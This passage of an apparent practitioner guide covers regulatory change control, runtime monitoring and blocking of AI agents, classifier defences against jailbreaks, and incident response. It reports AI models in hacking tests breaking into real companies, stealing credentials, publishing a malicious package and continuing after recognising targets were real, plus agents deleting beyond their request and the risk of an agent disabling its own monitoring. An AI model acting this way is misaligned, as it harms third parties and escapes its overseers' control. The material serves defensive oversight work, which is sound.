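For some products, a company also needs a regulator's permission to release a new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires the maker of a medical device to apply again before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Applying for every such change would be slow, so a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again.

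The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Under the December 2024 version, the maker has to state in advance the results a change must achieve. Suppose a company sells software that finds signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the software still finds at least 92 percent of strokes in a separate set of scans. If the retrained model finds 91 percent, the company can't release it under the plan.

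A maker that departs from its plan will probably need a new application, and selling the changed device without one can lead to seizure or a court order. The FDA also guards against slow drift when a maker seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one. If the older device has a plan, the maker must generally use the version that existed before any changes under that plan.

Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. The researchers saw this as a missed opportunity and thought makers faced barriers not yet identified. Some makers may not have intended any changes large enough to need a plan.

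The FDA has not decided how to regulate devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. The agency asked, among other things, how device makers could detect and respond to updates to another company's model, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent hundreds of responses by the time comments closed on 19 October, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Formal policy could be months or years away, according to a law firm's alert, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

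The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has suggested this trade before for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". High-risk systems include many that evaluate job applicants and some medical devices. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or if it changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Another company that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's legal duties.

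Like the FDA, the EU lets companies plan for some changes in advance. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider described in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. But the provider often carries out this assessment itself, while the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before authorising it.

The Act originally set most duties for high-risk systems to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A company needs to check which date now applies to its kind of system.

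Both sets of rules work best when someone changes the system deliberately and knows what changed. Lenz points out that under the FDA's quality rules a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative AI device can drift without a design change. Zara's unexplained improvement in May would be just as hard to classify under the EU's definition. A supplier's update to the model could be a substantial modification, but a different mix of applicants would not be a change to the system, and micro1 can't tell from its records which happened.

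## Monitoring and blocking while the system runs

An agent may take thousands of actions between two rounds of tests. Monitoring software checks these actions as they happen or soon afterwards, and people review some of those it flags. Because harmful actions are usually rare, even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### One action from request to result

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which software decides whether to allow each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their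 own computer.

The program around the model should always start by recording the request, including the exact command, the time, the account, the version of the agent and the memories the agent had read. If the program waits until the command has finished, a command that crashes the machine may leave no trace.

Fixed rules then let low-risk actions through. In auto mode, the agent can read files and search text without a further check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because people can review those changes with version-control software. These rules don't cover deleting branches on a server, so the command goes to a filter that uses little compute, a language model that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags the command, the same model examines it again and reasons step by step before deciding. At both stages the model receives the user's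 messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.

If the second check clears the command, it runs. Otherwise the program blocks it and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can look for a safer way to do the job, such as first asking the user which branches they meant. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks a person. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the program ends the session.

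Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter response that the company set up for risky tests of its unreleased models. When a monitor detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic measured auto mode's checks on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the harmful ones. Adding the second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

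A separate program scans what the agent's tools return, such as web pages, and adds a warning if the text seems to contain planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this defence, and it tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so it is hard to tell from this test how much the extra checks contributed.

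### When to hold an action for a person

A company could instead ask a person to approve every action. Anthropic compared the two methods by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced an ordinary permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

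Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. An engineer in charge of a live database would probably be more careful. But the decline within a session is a good reason to ask for approval rarely. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it submits but only 3 percent of its requests to approve a single action. A company can therefore reserve human approval for a few large decisions, such as the plan for a whole task or an irreversible change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

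### Blocking or reviewing afterwards

A blocking monitor and after-the-fact review can use the same model and the same instructions. They differ mainly in when they run.

| | Blocking monitor | After-the-fact review |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The agent waits for each check | The agent doesn't wait, but harm can continue until someone acts |
| Cost | Each check must be quick, and a false alarm interrupts useful work | Checks can be slow and thorough, and a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time |
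| Coverage | The requested action and what came before it | Whole tasks and their results, and patterns across many tasks |

If the billing agent gave one customer ten $90 refunds in a week and each looked reasonable alone, only after-the-fact review would reveal the pattern. This review can also include searching old records for a problem that nobody was looking for at the time.

The choice depends mostly on time. Let T be the time from an action until nobody can undo its harm. Let L be the delay before a reviewer sees the alert, and R the time the reviewer then needs to stop or reverse the action. After-the-fact review can prevent the harm only if

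L + R < T

A team should therefore block an action when the agent can complete the harm faster than a person can respond.

*How we monitor internal coding agents* reports that OpenAI sends its more serious alerts to a person within 30 minutes. That person might need another 15 minutes to act. An agent can permanently delete a folder in a second, so a company with these response times has to block the deletion or remove the agent's permission to delete. If the agent can only move folders to a 30-day holding area, reviewing its actions afterward is fast enough. The company also needs to block the agent from showing a customer someone else's invoice, because the harm occurs as soon as the customer reads it. For small losses, such as a mistaken $5 refund, the company may decide that blocking costs more than it saves.

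L can be very long if nobody reads the records. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, and only after the tests had finished. In August 2026 it found that one of its models had broken into outside systems during a test in January. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed the case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found no further cases of similar severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* commented that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale.

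### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, and 100 of them are harmful. The company's monitor detects 95 percent of harmful actions and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Each day it produces

100 × 0.95 = 95 true alerts

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If each alert takes a reviewer five minutes, reading them all takes about 840 hours a day, which is full-time work for 105 people. The reviewers would also get used to dismissing alerts, as the testers got used to approving commands.

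The monitor produces so many false alerts because there are about 100,000 harmless actions for every harmful one, not because it is a bad monitor. When the share of harmful cases (the base rate) is this low, the reviewers' workload depends more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate.

Now suppose the company puts every alert through a second check that detects 95 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If the two checks err independently, this leaves

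95 × 0.95 ≈ 90 true alerts

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alerts

Two people can read these 190 alerts in a day, but the company misses ten harmful actions a day instead of five. The company can also afford an expensive second check, because it runs on only about 0.1 percent of the actions. Even if the second check costs 100 times as much per action as the first, it adds about 10 percent to the bill.

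The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the two checks make mistakes independently. A legitimate bulk deletion is likely to trigger almost any monitor, so a harmless action that triggers one check is more likely than other harmless actions to trigger the second. If the second check also flags 30 percent of the first check's 10,000 false alerts, 3,000 remain.

Auto mode gives some idea of how a real second check performs. Its two stages use the same model and information, so their errors are probably related. The second stage cleared about 95 percent of the filter's false alarms and still flagged about 89 percent of the harmful actions the filter had caught. A similar second check would leave the company with about 84 true alerts and 470 false ones. That is still far fewer than 10,000, but it is almost five times as many false alerts as the calculation that assumes independent errors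 predicts.

The checks are less likely to make the same errors if they use different models or different information. The OpenAI researcher says the company examines each agent's work several times with different monitors, some of them older models. Using older models also addresses a concern among readers of the post that the newest model might not report its own misbehaviour.

A team can accept more false alarms when people don't have to review the flags. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, 10 million actions would lead to 40,000 wrongful blocks. That would overwhelm human reviewers, but after most of these blocks the agent only has to try once more.

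Each check discards some true alerts, so a team needs to measure detection at the end of the pipeline. Developers measure detection by planting artificial records of harmful behaviour and counting how many their monitors flag. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag such records but not how many reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI concluded that outsiders can't judge how well either company's after-the-fact review works. It wants companies to publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share that the reviewer then escalates, and the delay before detection.

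According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's filters pass only about 50 records a week to researchers for the final, human stage of review. Anthropic also found that its reviewers had dismissed some flawed training tasks as false positives after automated monitors had correctly flagged them.

### Monitors that read conversations

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are blocking monitors that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution, and had a language model write example conversations from it. They trained one classifier on these examples to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model writes it. Either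 can block the conversation, and the second can stop an answer partway through.

The researchers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They invited 405 people to look for one in an early prototype and offered up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got detailed answers to all ten test questions. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. A team therefore has to test the whole pipeline as well as the classifier.

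The prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version. In automated tests with attacks kept out of training, the protected model refused more than 95 percent, compared with 14 percent for the unprotected model. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 percent more computing. At 10 million conversations a day, that increase would mean 38,000 extra refusals, nearly all of them presumably wrong.

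*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for monitoring by using a lightweight filter to select traffic for a stronger second check. The filter is a probe, a simple formula that scores numbers the model already computes internally while writing an answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The system combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

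The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | Extra computing (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
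| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computing overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1 percent extra computing, down from 23.7 percent in 2025.

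The gain in accuracy is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but the older design in their own comparison refused 0.073 percent. Two intermediate versions refused less often than the final one. The low vulnerability rate comes from one discovery in about 198,000 attempts, and one is too few to show that the final system resists attacks better than the version before it. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing, though experts outside the main test programme had found some for the version with two classifiers.

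Errors were more independent between the probe and the separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. This supports giving two checks different information. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured this independence on attempted attacks, so the result does not show whether the two checks raise false alarms on the same harmless conversations.

These results also cover a narrow subject that people can describe fairly well in advance. A team should not expect the same accuracy from a monitor that judges actions, because whether an agent may delete a folder, for example, depends on who owns it and what the user meant.

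### Which monitors would have caught Anthropic's incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic tested its monitors on the records of three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Those hacking tests had run without the safeguards that protect released models, so Anthropic could check what each monitor would have done.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
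|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitors for escapes from a test environment | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers that block hacking | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| After-the-fact monitor | Missed, with about 1% of actions flagged | Caught, with about 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Caught, though probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

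Anthropic built the monitors in the top row after the incidents to detect this kind of behaviour, so their success does not show that they would catch a different kind in future.

The hacking classifiers would have stopped all three runs almost at once, because the instructions described an attack. They would also have stopped a harmless hacking exercise, so Anthropic does not use them in such tests. They suit a product whose ordinary users have no need to attack anything. When Anthropic left out the instructions and scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each record.

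Auto mode had a different purpose, so its results are better evidence of how a general monitor handles a case its makers did not plan for. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have prevented the harm in the Opus 4.7 incident and broadly stopped Mythos 5, but might not have stopped the research model. Auto mode calls in a person after three blocks in a row, which helps explain the difference. If blocks fell at random, the chance that any given three actions in a row would all be blocked is 29 percent at Mythos 5's block rate, but about 0.03 percent at the research model's. The limit of 20 blocks per session would stop the research model after about 290 checked actions on average, perhaps long after the damage was done.

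The after-the-fact monitor flagged about 1 percent of actions in the Mythos 5 record when it could see the model's written reasoning. It did much better, flagging about 50 percent, when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the commands and their results. But for the research model, the written reasoning seems to have been what exposed the harm. Since neither version was better in every case, a team can run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

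Auto mode did badly on the research model and the after-the-fact monitor did badly on Mythos 5. Because they did badly on different models, the two together would have caught all three incidents. Three cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but they support using monitors that differ in what they read and when they act.

### What else to monitor

An agent can also fail in ways that no check on individual actions would catch, for example by becoming slower or less useful. In a March 2026 NIST report, Rao and colleagues divide the monitoring of released AI systems into six kinds. The table applies them to the billing agent.

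| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Example for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of refunds that follow the rules |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Response times and failed connections to the invoice tool |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | How often customers give up and ask for a person |
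| Security | Attacks and misuse | Instructions hidden in invoices |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and other rules | Whether the agent gives the notices that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether one group of customers gets fewer valid refunds |

Rao and colleagues also collected the obstacles that practitioners face, drawing on 87 papers and on three workshops with more than 250 participants in spring 2025. The report does not measure how common each obstacle is, and some of the tools have improved since then. But most of the obstacles are organisational or financial, and better models will not remove those.

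Participants repeatedly asked who should monitor a system and who should fix the problems found. One company may supply the billing agent's model, another its invoice tool and a third the computers it runs on, and each can assume that another is monitoring the agent. Some participants did not know what their organisation planned to do when a monitor found something unusual. A team can settle both points before release by naming a person to handle each kind of alert and writing down what that person may shut off.

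Logs are often scattered in the same way. If the model's supplier, the invoice service and the refund program each keep their own, it is hard to trace one refund from the customer's message to the payment. Giving each task a number that appears in every log makes this much easier, but the suppliers have to cooperate.

Gradual decline, or drift, is hard to detect because live work rarely comes with correct answers to check against. A monitor can count the billing agent's refunds every day, but someone has to read a sample of cases to estimate how many were right. Participants also had no agreed thresholds for acting on a change.

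Long agent tasks are expensive to monitor, and human review adds to the cost. Some participants expected organisations to skip monitoring unless it became cheaper. The successor to the constitutional classifiers shows that monitoring can use much less computing power. That saving does not extend to human review, which is another reason to reduce the false alerts that reach people.

Monitoring can also threaten privacy. A complete record of the billing agent's work contains customers' names, purchases and complaints, which anyone with access to the log can read. The company can mask details that reviewers don't need, restrict who may open full records and delete them after a set period. But if it deletes them too early, it may be unable to trace the cause of a later action. The storage agent saved its note about the obsolete folder in March and acted on it in June, so a company that kept records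 for only 30 days could not have found out where the note came from.

Even a large developer can have gaps that it doesn't know about. Anthropic discovered that 133 million chats with contractors had run without its biological-weapons classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company thought this was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. But it said the discovery made it more likely that it had similar problems it did not know about. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents covers 99.9 percent of traffic, and the rest comes mainly from unusual or local set-ups. Those may be riskier than average, because other standard protections could be missing there too.

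### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its own monitor can switch it off, deliberately or by accident. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete its own logs because they are large. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 risk report that there were simple ways to disable its monitoring of internal agents. The company left the details out of the public version.

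Auto mode's standard rules block attempts to turn off logging or change the agent's own permissions. These rules help, but they depend on the same checks that miss 17 percent of other harmful actions. Limiting the agent's permissions is safer. The monitor should run under a separate account, on a machine the agent can't control, and the agent's account should have no right to change the monitor's settings. The agent's program can send new records to the log but should not be able to edit or delete old ones.

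The agent's actions should also have to pass through the monitor. If the refund program accepts only requests the monitor has approved, the agent gains nothing by bypassing the monitor. The team then has to decide what happens when the monitor fails. The refund program can wait, but a hospital's agent may need a person ready to take over, because stopping the work could itself cause harm.

People can weaken monitoring too. Anthropic was building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with fewer protections. A company should require a second person to approve any change to the monitor. It should also set up an alert for when records stop arriving, since missing records could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of problems. Every day, it can run a harmless action that the monitor should flag and check that the alert reaches the person on duty.

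## Responding when something goes wrong

When an alert reaches the person on duty, the company has to stop the agent, work out what it did and repair the damage. NIST's guide to this work, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced an edition from 2012, when organisations usually dealt with an incident within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and advise organisations to share lessons as soon as they learn them.

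The guide covers computer systems in general, but a team that runs an AI agent can turn its advice into eight steps: prepare, detect, contain, preserve evidence, repair, notify, find the cause, and feed the result into tests. The steps overlap, because a company may have to warn a victim long before it knows the cause.

### Hacking tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

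Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. In these cases, Irregular, an outside testing company, provided the network. Anthropic told the models that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access.

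Claude Opus 4.7 was given the task of attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company on the internet and broke into it. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the company's systems as real, but this never made it stop.

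Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, expecting a fictional company to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems.

In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

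Anthropic later tried out its monitors on these incidents. The usual runtime controls were off so that Anthropic could measure what the models themselves could do. Safety therefore depended on isolation, an early-stage control that had failed before the models started work. The models didn't have to break out of anything, and Axios had to correct the first version of *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point. Somebody could have found the open connection by checking every route to the internet before the tests began.

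### How long detection took

Anthropic began its search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By Friday it had found the three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

News of two other cases that summer also took a long time to reach the people affected. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Fortune (2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

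| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests | April, for the earliest | 23–24 July | 27 July |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June | By September | September |
| Claude's false police tip | July | By about September | About September |

Anthropic took 12 to 16 weeks to find the earliest incidents, depending on when in April they happened, and then three days to notify the victims. Notifying them faster could have saved three days at most, while searching the records in May could have saved about two months. The January break-in that Anthropic found in August went unnoticed even longer. These figures cover only incidents that developers eventually found, so they don't show how long others stay hidden.

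The two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not raised the alarm either, because they had not noticed the intrusion. Nelson and colleagues advise companies to give outsiders a way to report suspected incidents and to take the reports seriously, but a company can't rely on such reports to find out what its agent has done.

A team also has to decide beforehand what counts as an incident. The US legal definition that Nelson and colleagues use includes violations of an organisation's security policies. This is useful for agents, which can do harm with a valid account while trying to finish their assigned task. If the definition required an intruder or a malfunction, staff might dismiss that harm as a misunderstanding.

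### Preparing for an incident

The team should name who handles each alert and what that person may shut off. Before release, it should also list every password, key and access token that lets the agent use another system, and name someone who can cancel each one at any hour. The team also needs regular copies of the agent's memory, stored where the agent can't change them.

Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts with suppliers set out each side's responsibilities in an incident, including whether a supplier may switch off a service on its own authority. For an AI system, the contract should also specify who checks that the test machines are isolated before a test and who reads the logs afterwards. Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas about whether the test machines could reach the internet, and a written isolation check that both had to sign might have exposed the disagreement.

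Teams should also rehearse stopping an agent. Every few months, for example, somebody can start a harmless test agent, ask the person on duty to stop it, and measure the time until its last action. A drill might show that this takes 40 minutes because the only person with the right password is on a plane, and the team can then fix the problem before a real incident.

### Stopping the agent and its copies

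To stop an agent, the team should cancel its credentials at the services that accept them. The invoice service and the refund program will then reject its requests, whatever the model does. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because the instruction only adds to the text the model reads, and the model may not follow it. Changing a password may leave existing connections open, so the team also has to end those.

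An agent may also have credentials that nobody gave it. Mythos 5 opened an email account and a PyPI account for itself, and both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 took credentials from their victims. Anthropic could stop its own tests, but it could not revoke another company's credentials. The victim has to finish the containment, which is a practical reason to notify victims quickly even if the law allows more time.

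A company may be running hundreds of copies of one agent, and a fault in the model, the system prompt or a shared memory can affect all of them. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, so ending one run would not have prevented the attacks in the others. If a company has 500 copies of its billing agent, each taking three actions a minute, and the person on duty needs 15 minutes to stop them, the copies will take another 22,500 actions in that time.

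The team therefore needs a single switch at a point every copy depends on, such as the service that passes requests to the model. The team also has to stop scheduled tasks and any programs the agents have started, because these can continue without the model. Mythos 5's package ran on other people's computers whenever they installed it. Stopping the model would not have removed the package from PyPI, where PyPI's own security systems took it down.

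Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests a day before it had identified all the incidents. This was sensible because delaying tests harms few people. A company whose agent serves customers may lose more from a complete stop. It could first remove the tools that can do damage, such as the one that issues refunds, and let the agent keep answering questions while staff investigate.

Responders to an ordinary break-in sometimes move the attacker into a sandbox to watch what they do, though Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment can be dangerous. A team dealing with its own agent seldom has to take that risk, because it can stop the agent at once and study a saved copy later.

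### Keeping the evidence

The team should save a copy of the agent's state and records before repairing anything. A running agent keeps changing its memory, and a repair can erase the only trace of what went wrong. The copy should contain the memory, the exact text the model received, the results its tools returned, the model's version and settings, and any reasoning the model wrote. A company that rents its model should ask the supplier to keep the same version available, because a newer one may behave differently in a replay.

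Written reasoning was important in Anthropic's investigation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The commands alone would have shown the attack but not this change in its reasoning. Written reasoning may not fully explain why a model acted, and Anthropic is also examining the models' internal states.

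Nelson and colleagues recommend protecting incident records from changes and limiting who can read them, because the records can describe weaknesses that other attackers could use. An agent's records may also contain data it stole, so masking and access limits matter even more for them than for ordinary logs.

### Repairing memory

Nelson and colleagues advise checking a backup for signs of compromise before restoring it. This can be difficult with an agent's memory because a harmful entry may look ordinary. The storage agent's note about the obsolete folder, for example, was still correct in April. A backup from that month would look clean, but restoring it in June would bring the dangerous note back.

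Deleting one bad entry may not be enough either. Suppose the billing agent reads an invoice with a planted instruction and saves the lesson that customers from a certain company always qualify for refunds. Over the next week, it writes five more lessons based on the first. If the team deletes only the first lesson, the agent may still act on the other five. The team can trace them if the program recorded which task each lesson came from and which earlier lessons the model had read when it wrote it.

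Without such a record, the team must either restore a backup from before the invoice arrived, which loses all later lessons, or search the memory by hand. For an agent that can spend money, losing a week of lessons will often be the better choice. The team should keep the memory read-only until it has tested the restored version, so that the agent can't relearn the same lesson from another copy of the invoice.

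### Repairing behaviour with no faulty line

The programmer at the online shop could rewrite the line that let strangers send commands to the database. No single line of code made Opus 4.7 continue after it had recognised a real company. Its behaviour came from the combination of its weights, instructions and surroundings, and a team can change any of them.

Retraining is the slowest repair, and a customer who rents the model usually has to leave it to the supplier. Removing a permission or adding a rule to the blocking monitor is quicker. Returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is also quicker, but it only works if that version didn't have the fault.

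Anthropic first tightened security around its models. It added the monitors that block escape attempts, moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation, and paused higher-risk training exercises for several weeks. By 31 August, most of the exercises had resumed, but some were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

It also asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if somebody has left a connection open. If a model is instead told "You do not have internet access" and this is wrong, it may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of a simulation.

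### Telling the people affected

A company's agent can harm people who have never heard of the company. The notice should therefore explain what the agent did and when, which accounts or data it reached, and how the recipient can check. Anthropic gave PyPI's operators technical details of the malicious package for this purpose. Three days after sending its first notices, Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation.

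A company whose agent has taken someone's passwords should warn that person immediately, even if it can't yet fully explain what happened. It can send a short notice and correct it later. California and New York similarly let developers amend reports to the authorities after filing them.

### Legal deadlines and what starts them

The table covers laws written specifically for AI. Ordinary data-breach laws and contracts can impose other deadlines, some of them shorter.

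| Law | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Determining that a critical safety incident happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Becoming aware of a serious incident | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

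The California law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same size threshold and 24-hour rule. Developers there report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and a large developer that fails to report can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

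New York's reporting period is shorter than California's and may also start earlier. A company in California might argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until it completes its investigation. In New York, it can't wait for certainty once the facts support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If both laws had applied to an incident discovered on 24 July, the deadlines would have been 8 August in California and 27 July in New York.

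Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. It has to involve one of the following:

- death or injury after somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

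None of Anthropic's three incidents appears to qualify, based on the facts it has published. The models broke into real companies, but nobody reported an injury or damage on that scale, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment. The false police tip would not qualify either. A company that reports only what these laws require could therefore not disclose most of the incidents that researchers and other developers would learn from.

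The public may not see the reports that developers file, because California and New York both exempt them from public-records requests. Even the California politicians who receive the reports may get versions with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). California will publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027, and New York from 2028.

The EU's threshold is lower. A serious incident there includes one death, serious harm to a person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system, which could be a small company using somebody else's model, must report the incident. If the organisation using the system can't reach the provider, for instance because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, it must take over the provider's duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. National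 authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page.

To protect evidence, the Act also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A team that wants to experiment on the agent should therefore work on a copy.

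The EU AI Act's *Article 73* page, in an online edition of the law, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reporting. In July, however, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act, enacting the delay the Commission had proposed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the new dates for high-risk obligations as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. It does not mention Article 73 separately, and the article is in a different chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider should get legal advice before assuming that incident reporting has been delayed too.

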